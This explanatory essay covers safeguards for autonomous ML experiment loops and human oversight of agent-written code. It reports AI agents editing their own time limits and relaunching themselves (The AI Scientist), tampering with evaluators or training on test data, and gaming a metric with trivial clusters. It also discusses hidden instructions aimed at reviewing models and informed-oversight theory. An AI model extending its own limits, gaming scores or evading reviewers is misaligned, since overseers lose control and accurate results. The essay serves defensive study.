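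That similarity score is an uncertain forecast. Agreement between the two models' outputs counts for 35% of it, so a conversion with full marks on everything else can pass with only 72 out of 100 for agreement. Ray and colleagues say they haven't tested how well the threshold predicts the results of full training. Amazon checked more directly in System B. When a design change worked in small experiments, Amazon tested it again on a larger dataset before adopting it.

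### Budgets that the program can't edit

A time limit guarantees that a run ends, whatever the code contains, as long as the program can't change the limit. With such a limit, the cancellation script is safe to start even with the rule "stop when validation accuracy reaches 95%". Without one, the script might run forever, because accuracy may never reach 95%.

The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and two universities, is the standard example of what can go wrong. It wrote and ran its own machine-learning experiments, with a limit of two hours for each. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when experiments took too long, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one such edit, which raised the limit from two hours to four. In another run, the script contained a command to start itself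 again, and the number of copies grew until a person intervened. A third run saved the model after every update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

These edits required no sophisticated planning. The limit was a number in code that the agent was allowed to change, and raising it was an easy way to get past the error. The developers found the edits easy to spot and fix. A later account of the system, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), still describes it as having "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning little separation between the generated code and the machine it runs on.

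A time limit is reliable only if the software that starts the job enforces it and stops every copy the script has launched. Storage needs a separate cap. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a system that lets its coding agent choose a time limit for each program, up to a hard maximum. *CodeScientist* (2025) sets limits of 90 minutes for each round of debugging, six hours for all rounds together and $10 in total. The six-hour limit matters because an agent that uses its full 90 minutes every time reaches it after four rounds.

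LinkedIn keeps the budget for an AutoResearch search in a separate program, along with the history of experiments and the current best model, so an agent can't get more time by rewriting the training script. Searches usually last 48 to 72 hours.

A budget limits the damage from a bad run but doesn't make the run useful. The eleven failures in System B happened because a time limit stopped the runs, as intended. A time limit can also affect which program wins, since a mediocre method that trains quickly may beat a better one that needs longer. A program that saves its model only at the end will have no saved model if it runs out of time.

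### Locked evaluators and restricted access

A read-only evaluator prevents the agent from rewriting the code that computes the score. In *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), Atinafu and Cohen used scripted attacks to test this protection on three small machine-learning tasks. Locking the evaluator stopped attempts to change the score but not attempts to train on the test data. Blocking access to the test files had the opposite result, and only the two measures together stopped both. When ordinary agents worked on the tasks, locking the evaluator raised the typical running time by 25% to 31%.

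The agents used small language models, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how current models behave. But both protections are needed whatever the model, because an agent can copy the answers into training without touching the evaluator, or change the evaluator without having the answers.

Locking the evaluator file may not be enough if the agent's own script calls the evaluator and prints the result, as in Karpathy's autoresearch. The script could score the wrong model or print a different number than the evaluator returned. It is safer for a separate process to compute the score from a saved model or a file of predictions.

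Even when an agent can't change the evaluator, it can raise the score without serving the score's purpose. Chandran and colleagues write that their agents could not game the metric because the evaluator was immutable, yet the same paper describes how System B's agent raised coherence with tiny clusters. Locking the evaluator guaranteed that it computed coherence correctly, but didn't fix the flaw in using coherence as the metric.

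Restrictions on files and the network limit what a program can reach. At LinkedIn, training jobs can read production data but not change it, and members' data never enters the language model's input. The agent has to go through a separate service to submit an experiment or export a model, and an engineer must approve any deployment. These limits protect the company from much of what a faulty or deceptive program might do, as long as the program can't bypass the system that enforces them. Atinafu and Cohen's tests didn't include attempts to break out of that system.

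Access restrictions can't remove the answers that a program needs for training. The leak through cancellation rates by postcode, for example, happens without the script opening any forbidden file. A separate system could hold the 1,000 validation answers, as in *AIRA2*, but the script would then have to send its predictions there for scoring.

### Automatic stopping

An automatic stopping rule can end a single training run or the whole search. For a single run, the easiest case is an error that has become infinite or "not a number", because the remaining steps can't repair it. A rule that also stops runs with poor early scores saves more time but may discard good settings, as with the learning rate of 0.01 after one pass.

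A flat error curve is another possible signal. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mentions that during the training of BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, the error stopped improving for seven days before a developer noticed. An alarm could have alerted the developer much sooner, although it would not have found the cause.

Amazon's System A checked the progress of the search as a whole. If the best score had improved by less than 8% over five iterations, a third agent, the Criticizer, suggested a new direction. The team had found that the rule reacted to noise with a window of three iterations and wasted too much computing time with a window of eight. In one case, the Criticizer told the writing agent to stop changing the model and represent the purchase data differently. The best score then rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three iterations.

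The same rule could end a search instead of redirecting it, but another system would probably need different thresholds. No rule based on progress would have stopped System B's agent from making smaller and smaller clusters, because the score was improving.

### Rules learned from good runs

TrainCheck, the tool that Jiang, Zhou and colleagues built, looks inside the training process instead of at the error curve. It relies on invariants, rules that should hold at every step of a correct run. For example, the step that updates the weights should actually change them. TrainCheck learns such rules as follows:

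1. It records what happens inside several training programs that are known to work, including the calls to library functions and the changes to the model.
2. It proposes rules that fit these recordings, along with the conditions under which each rule applies.
3. It attaches the relevant rules to a new program and reports any violation while the program runs.

Six example programs produced about 3,000 rules, from which the researchers kept the 100 that seemed most useful.

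The main example comes from BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights that trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. Each GPU in a group kept its own copy of some small layers, and these copies should have stayed identical. A library bug limited the size of the updates on only one GPU, so the copies drifted apart. The program reported no error, the training curve looked normal, and the developers didn't notice for ten days. In a reproduction, TrainCheck reported the bug at the third training step, one step after it first had any effect.

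The damage also grew slowly. In a small model with the same bug, merging the different copies raised the validation error by 1.1% after 2,000 steps and by 3.1% after 4,000, so a short trial would have shown little unless it compared the copies directly.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors:

| Method | Errors found, of 20 |
|---|---|
| TrainCheck | 18 |
| Alarms based on error, accuracy and similar curves | 2 |
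| Rules about the dimensions of the data | 1 |

TrainCheck found all 18 within one step of the fault taking effect. Its false-alarm rate on correct programs was below 2% when it had learned from five or six similar examples. It usually slowed training by less than 2%, although one very small program took 1.6 times as long. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, March 2026) presented TrainCheck as an open-source tool and still described the usual monitoring signals as coarse and noisy.

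One of the two errors TrainCheck missed made training stop too early, and the other corrupted the saved model. In both cases the individual training steps were correct, and TrainCheck doesn't track the variables that would have revealed the mistake. It also can't check non-Python code and isn't designed to find poor hyperparameters.

How well TrainCheck works depends on the examples it gets its rules from. It found 91% of the errors it was able to detect at all when the rules came from two earlier versions of the same program, and 76% when they came from five randomly chosen tutorials. If an agent writes code with an unusual feature that none of the examples use, TrainCheck has no rules for checking that feature.

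The cancellation script could probably pass all of these rules while leaking the validation answers, because gradient descent would work correctly at every step even with a column that should not have been there. TrainCheck and a reader who looks for leaks therefore complement each other. The reader would have had little chance of finding BLOOM's bug by reading the training script, because the bug was in a library.

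### A fresh test afterwards

Of these safeguards, only a final test on new data measures the selected model directly. At LinkedIn, AutoResearch compares the selected model with the original on data the search did not use. Of 100 production models, 28 improved.

Some of those 28 may owe their improvement to luck. A model that is no better than the original still has about an even chance of scoring slightly higher on the new data. Ray and colleagues give the size of the gain on held-out data for only one example, a 1.2% rise in a measure of how well the model ranks cases. Their most impressive example, a 9.3% improvement in recommending connections, comes from a fixed evaluation set, and they don't say whether the search had also used it.

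Amazon's test on 11 dates is more informative because it shows how much the result varies. A company with cancellation records from several months could do the same. It should decide beforehand to report the average, since choosing the best month would bring back the selection bias.

A test on new data after the run comes too late to save computing time, and if it uses the same score, it has the same faults. For example, a hierarchy of one-book clusters would probably score well on new books too. Amazon and LinkedIn both tested their models on stored data, but a model that predicts past clicks and purchases well may do worse when it changes what customers see.

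### What each safeguard covers

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the deployments and experiments, and they assume the team set up each safeguard correctly. "Partly" means the safeguard catches some cases or only reduces the damage.

| Safeguard | Crashes and idle hardware | Runaway time or storage | Tampering and forbidden data | Silent errors | Lucky best score | Loophole in the score |
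|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model or person reading the code | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Short trial run | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Extrapolation from small runs | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Time and storage limits outside the program | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Read-only evaluator | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Restricted files and network | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
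| Automatic stopping | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Learned rules (TrainCheck) | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Fresh test afterwards | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |

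## Approving a loop whose code keeps changing

Unlike a time limit enforced from outside, which applies to any program an agent might write, a review covers only the code the reviewer has read. This difference hardly matters if the company runs the cancellation script once. But if the company lets the agent improve the script overnight, the person who approves the run that evening is approving every version the agent will write before morning, even though only the first version exists at that point.

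The person approving the loop can still read a good deal, including the evaluator, the agent's instructions, the rule for keeping a change, and the list of files and services the programs can reach. These will stay the same overnight if software outside the loop enforces them, but the training code, which usually gets most of a reviewer's attention, will change.

### Ninety-six versions in a night

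A loop that runs five-minute experiments, as Karpathy's autoresearch does, produces 96 versions in eight hours. If each version changes 20 lines, that makes 1,920 changed lines, and a person who reads 300 lines an hour needs 6.4 hours to read them. Reading the 60-line cancellation script in ten minutes would be slightly faster, at 360 lines an hour. The 20 changed lines and the 300 lines an hour are only illustrative, and the table shows the reading time for other values.

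| Changed lines per version | Lines in a night | At 150 lines an hour | At 300 lines an hour | At 600 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 480 | 3.2 hours | 1.6 hours | 0.8 hours |
| 20 | 1,920 | 12.8 hours | 6.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 60 (the whole script) | 5,760 | 38.4 hours | 19.2 hours | 9.6 hours |

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a study in which the lines of code one participant committed each week grew from a few hundred to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents. Reading that much code at 300 lines an hour would take 33 to 67 hours a week.

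The company could insist on approving each version before it runs. Twenty lines take four minutes to read, so each experiment would take nine minutes instead of five. Somebody would have to stay up all night to review the code, and the agent would finish 53 versions instead of 96.

Reading only the versions the loop kept is much faster. If it kept ten, the reviewer has 200 changed lines to read in the morning, which takes 40 minutes. But the other 86 programs also ran, and any of them could have copied a file or used an access key before the loop discarded it.

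A reviewer who reads the changes one at a time can also miss a fault that two of them create together. Suppose version 12 adds a column with each postcode's cancellation rate, correctly calculated from the training rows. Version 31 tidies the file by moving the line that splits the data below that calculation. Each change looks harmless, but the rate is now calculated from all the rows, including the validation answers. A reviewer who sees only the lines changed in version 31 has no reason to think of postcodes.

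A good record from earlier nights is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each version has the same unknown probability $p$ of being harmful, independently of the others, and the reviewer starts with no idea what $p$ is, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $n$ harmless versions, the chance that the next $m$ are all harmless is

$$\int_0^1 (n+1)(1-p)^n\,(1-p)^m\,dp = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

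One clean night of 96 versions therefore gives only about a 50% chance that the next night will be clean. It takes 19 clean nights to reach 95%. A reviewer usually knows something about the agent, so the starting assumption is too pessimistic. But the formula assumes that later versions are like earlier ones, and Codex's work on the Quran data became less trustworthy as it ran out of real improvements.

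### Informed oversight

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have studied a general version of this difficulty under the name "informed oversight". Taylor (2016) describes the research question as how to train a system to take actions that help an intelligent overseer accurately assess its performance.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem formally. An agent $A$ produces an action $y$, and an overseer $B$ gives it a reward $B(y)$. What the overseer really cares about is the action's value, $U(y)$. The arrangement works if the reward is an efficient estimate of the value relative to $A$, which roughly means that $A$ can't predict any error in it:

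$$E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(y)] \quad \text{for every } y$$

$E_A$ is the average according to the agent's own beliefs. If the equation holds, the action with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected value. If the agent knows of an action that the overseer will overrate, these can be different actions. For example, if the agent has noticed that the postcode column contains the validation answers and the reviewer hasn't, the agent can predict that the reviewer will overrate the version that uses this column.

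Arbital adds that the condition is hard to meet even if the overseer is smarter than the agent. A smarter reviewer may still not know a fact that the agent came across.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the resulting choice in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. In his example, an AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or they can refuse because they don't understand it, which permanently rules out a large range of things the system could do.

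Machine learning practitioners often choose a learning rate because it worked better than the alternatives, even though nobody can explain why. A reviewer who rejected every setting whose advantage they couldn't explain would reject most of what a hyperparameter search finds.

Christiano also proposed approval-directed agents, which take the action they expect an overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. The overseer doesn't have to write down a complete goal in advance and can correct the agent along the way. But the agent does only what looks good to the overseer, who may overlook better actions. Launching a search is hard to rate this way, because the rating should depend on the network the search produces, and the overseer has only the search code.

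The company's problem also differs from Christiano's, because informed oversight concerns facts that the agent knows and the overseer doesn't. Before the cancellation script runs, neither the agent nor the reviewer knows which of the 200 settings will win, so even an agent that honestly told the reviewer everything it knew couldn't answer that question.

### Explanations, assistants and restrictions

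One possible remedy is to have the agent explain its actions. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders discusses Christiano's suggestion to train the agent with a reward equal to the overseer's evaluation of its action plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. Saunders objects that this gives the agent the wrong incentive when a good explanation would lower the evaluation.

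Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer would give the leaking script 9 points out of 10 with no explanation but only 2 after an honest one, and that an informative explanation adds 3 points. The agent would then score 5 for explaining the script honestly and 9 for saying nothing. Raising the bonus to 8 would bring the honest score to 10, but it could also reward the agent for choosing a mediocre change that is easy to explain over an excellent one that is hard to explain. The mediocre change might get 4 points plus 8 for its explanation, while the excellent one gets 9 plus 1 for a poor explanation.

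The overseer could instead look at the agent's thought processes and so have all the information the agent has. *Informed oversight* objects that the overseer would need to understand something about how the agent's mind works, and a general solution should need only weak assumptions about that. ARC, the research group where Christiano later worked, includes a related tool in its plans, which would determine whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". Such a tool would be very useful for checking whether the winning cancellation network relies on complaints or on leaked answers, but reviewers can't use it today and will have it only if ARC's research works out.

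The overseer could also have AI assistants. In Christiano's more ambitious version, a person uses a weak model's help to supervise a slightly stronger model, then uses that model's help to supervise the next. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a critique whose writer saw no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables where this whole scheme works". Christiano's replies seemed to the writer to solve one difficulty by making others worse.

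That criticism is about supervising systems far more capable than people, so it gives little reason not to use a model to help read a training script. The practical objection is that the assistant may miss the same errors as the agent, especially if both are the same model.

The remaining option is to approve limits on what the code can do, instead of judging whether all 96 versions will be good. The reviewer asks whether any program the agent could write would be able to run for more than five minutes, reach the hidden customers or change the evaluator. One check of the system that enforces the limits can settle this for every version, including those the agent hasn't written yet. This is the only option that doesn't take more work as the agent writes more code.

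The search produces a model that somebody will use where the restrictions don't apply. A program that obeyed every limit can still produce a network that picks out customers who are moving away. Approving the restrictions makes it reasonable to start the loop, but the company needs to decide separately whether to use the resulting model.

### The case for removing people

Andrej Karpathy thinks people should let agents work without them where the results are easy to measure. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he had spent months tuning a training setup for GPT-2, an early language model, by hand. An agent then worked on it for one night and found fine adjustments he had overlooked. Some of them affected one another, so a person could easily miss them, but a systematic search could find them fairly easily. He tells researchers that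 "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck", and he thinks those at the large laboratories trust their intuition too much.

Karpathy limits the advice to areas with objective metrics, and expects AI progress to carry over less smoothly to work that is harder to measure. But an objective metric can still be the wrong one. Amazon's coherence score was objective, and the agent raised it by making clusters that each held one book. Karpathy's own example is a favourable case, because predicting unseen text is very close to what a language model is for. In autoresearch, people still choose the metric and write the agent's instructions, so they are out of the cycle of experiments but still involved in the project.

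Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, goes further and argues that people should stop routinely reviewing code altogether. He makes two objections to having agents write code and people check it:

- *It gives no real assurance.* An agent can write hundreds of plausible lines with subtle errors that a person reading them on a screen is unlikely to notice. The reviewer approves because the code looks right and the tests pass.
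- *It doesn't scale.* Agents increase the amount of code but not the number of hours people have to read it. The queue grows, and reviewers under time pressure become less careful.

Monperrus also points out that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working time on review, and that a proposed change often waits more than a day for a response. He would have a second agent review the code, and would call in a person only if that agent is unsure or the change crosses a set risk threshold. People would keep the final say on high-risk changes, new architectures and code for which somebody must be legally accountable.

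His doubts about human review have some support, since people miss many errors. But the paper is an argument without a new experiment, and its main evidence for agents' abilities comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults with tests that show whether a repair works. A training script usually has no test for the right answer, because the run is meant to find it. The plan to involve people when an agent is unsure also fails for silent errors that the agent doesn't notice.

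Monperrus accepts that a reviewing model can approve bad code without any warning, and suggests having several different models review each change and accepting it only if all of them approve. The benefit depends on how much their mistakes overlap. In the Django test, the best reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% of the correct ones. Three reviewers with those rates and independent errors would accept only 9% of the wrong patches, but they would reject 17% of the correct ones. If all three made the same mistakes, they would still accept 45% of the wrong patches. Monperrus concedes that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing model in the code, and that nobody has a complete defence against this.

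### What software teams are doing

Software teams seem to be keeping human review, at least in open source. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tracked pull requests by agents. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged ones had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the 14% that is normal for human-written code.

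This doesn't show how carefully anybody read the code. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who asked the agent to write it, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Whether agents' code gets more independent review than people's code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. Agarwal and colleagues also found that agents' pull requests attract less discussion, although Zhong and colleagues counted more rounds of comments on them. Another study they cite found that individual reviewers became less watchful over time.

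Because the numbers conflict, Agarwal and colleagues turned to what practitioners say about review. They used language models to label a sample of 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads, then built a theory from the labelled sample, with 26 concepts and 67 relationships between them. Its central claim is that AI can make software better or worse, depending on a team's expertise and how it organises review. They present this as a theory for others to test. Enthusiastic early adopters and companies selling review tools probably wrote a disproportionate share of the posts.

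### Control without reading the code

Ferris and Bonilla studied a woman who ran a healthcare practice's production platform, which handled scheduling and payroll and helped with note-taking. Coding agents wrote the platform and other agents reviewed it. She had no formal training in software engineering and no choice about whether to read the code. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice in 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

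She kept control of a few decisions. She described each feature and approved the plan before an agent started. She tried the result on a private copy of the platform, and nothing reached the live version without her agreement. She also chose which of the agents' proposed lessons to store for later sessions. The agents had no access to the live data. Ferris and Bonilla conclude that human control was concentrated where an agent's work became permanent or had real consequences.

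The weak point was the evidence she relied on. Several checks gave a reassuring answer to the wrong question:

| Check | What it established | What she needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Backup monitors | Some intermediate steps had happened | Whether a usable backup existed |
| An audit that had silently stopped | Nothing | Whether the system would pass |
| A summary report | The pass rate of the checks that returned a result | The pass rate of all the checks |
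| A monitor for stuck jobs | A job had been running for a long time | Whether the job had failed |

The summary report left out the checks that never ran, which is an easy mistake to make. If 88 of 100 checks pass, two fail and ten never run, the pass rate is 88%, but counting only the 90 results gives 98%. The last monitor did the most damage because it could act on its own output. It disrupted the platform by repeatedly trying to repair work that was running normally.

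The operator learned to test her checks by deliberately recreating a fault and confirming that the right check failed. Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with four outside lists of security requirements and found that the checks covered 69 of the 84 items. They stress that this coverage doesn't show the platform was secure, and that one operator's experience can't show whether her method leads to fewer defects.

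A team that approves an outer loop can copy her division of decisions, but it has less to look at. She could open a page and see whether the schedule was right, but the serious failures were in things she couldn't see, such as backups. A trained network is more like the backups, because the company learns about it almost entirely from numbers that other software reports.

Ferris and Bonilla compare the change to the arrival of FORTRAN in the 1950s, when programmers began to write in a higher-level language and let a compiler produce the machine code. As checking every machine instruction became impractical, people turned to proofs of compiler correctness, and then to standard sets of test programs. Ferris and Bonilla note that the comparison is limited, because a coding agent has to guess what an incomplete request means and may change its own tests. The source code given to a correct compiler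 determines what the machine code has to do, while an instruction such as "improve validation accuracy" leaves most of that open.

### What expert judgement of results adds

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when the code is sound and an expert judges the result. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had about six days, $3,000 for model use and additional GPU time. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model for tabular data was built for. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

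The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a script to reproduce every result. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Kirgis and colleagues also reviewed all the code the agents committed and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a claim look better.

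The authors rejected both papers anyway, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on personas had picked its main traits by hand and trained on a small dataset with little justification. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper on that question, called this "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". A reviewer would find no bug in code that tests six signals correctly, because the mistake is in what the agent inferred from the results.

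Reviews by other AI models raised many of the same points as the experts, including the hand-picked traits, but listed them among numerous minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Unlike the AI reviews, the experts judged which objections were fatal. The agents' own reviewing model never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, but Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether it was detecting poor work or would have rejected anything.

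By the time an expert sees the final paper, the agent has already spent the money. Judging by the logs, it would be better to review the work earlier. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration with three methods, but settled on one after about five hours, when an early test gave some positive results. A reviewer who compared the plan with the log on the first evening could have noticed this without reading any code and withheld approval for the remaining days.

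Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent framework, failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. The results don't contradict Karpathy, because neither question had a score for the agent to maximise. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development is open-ended in this way.

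The same kind of judgement can also help when a task has an objective score. In the cancellation example, the expert would be someone on the team that phones customers. They could read the top 50 names on the winning network's list before anyone makes a call, and might well notice that most of these customers are moving away.
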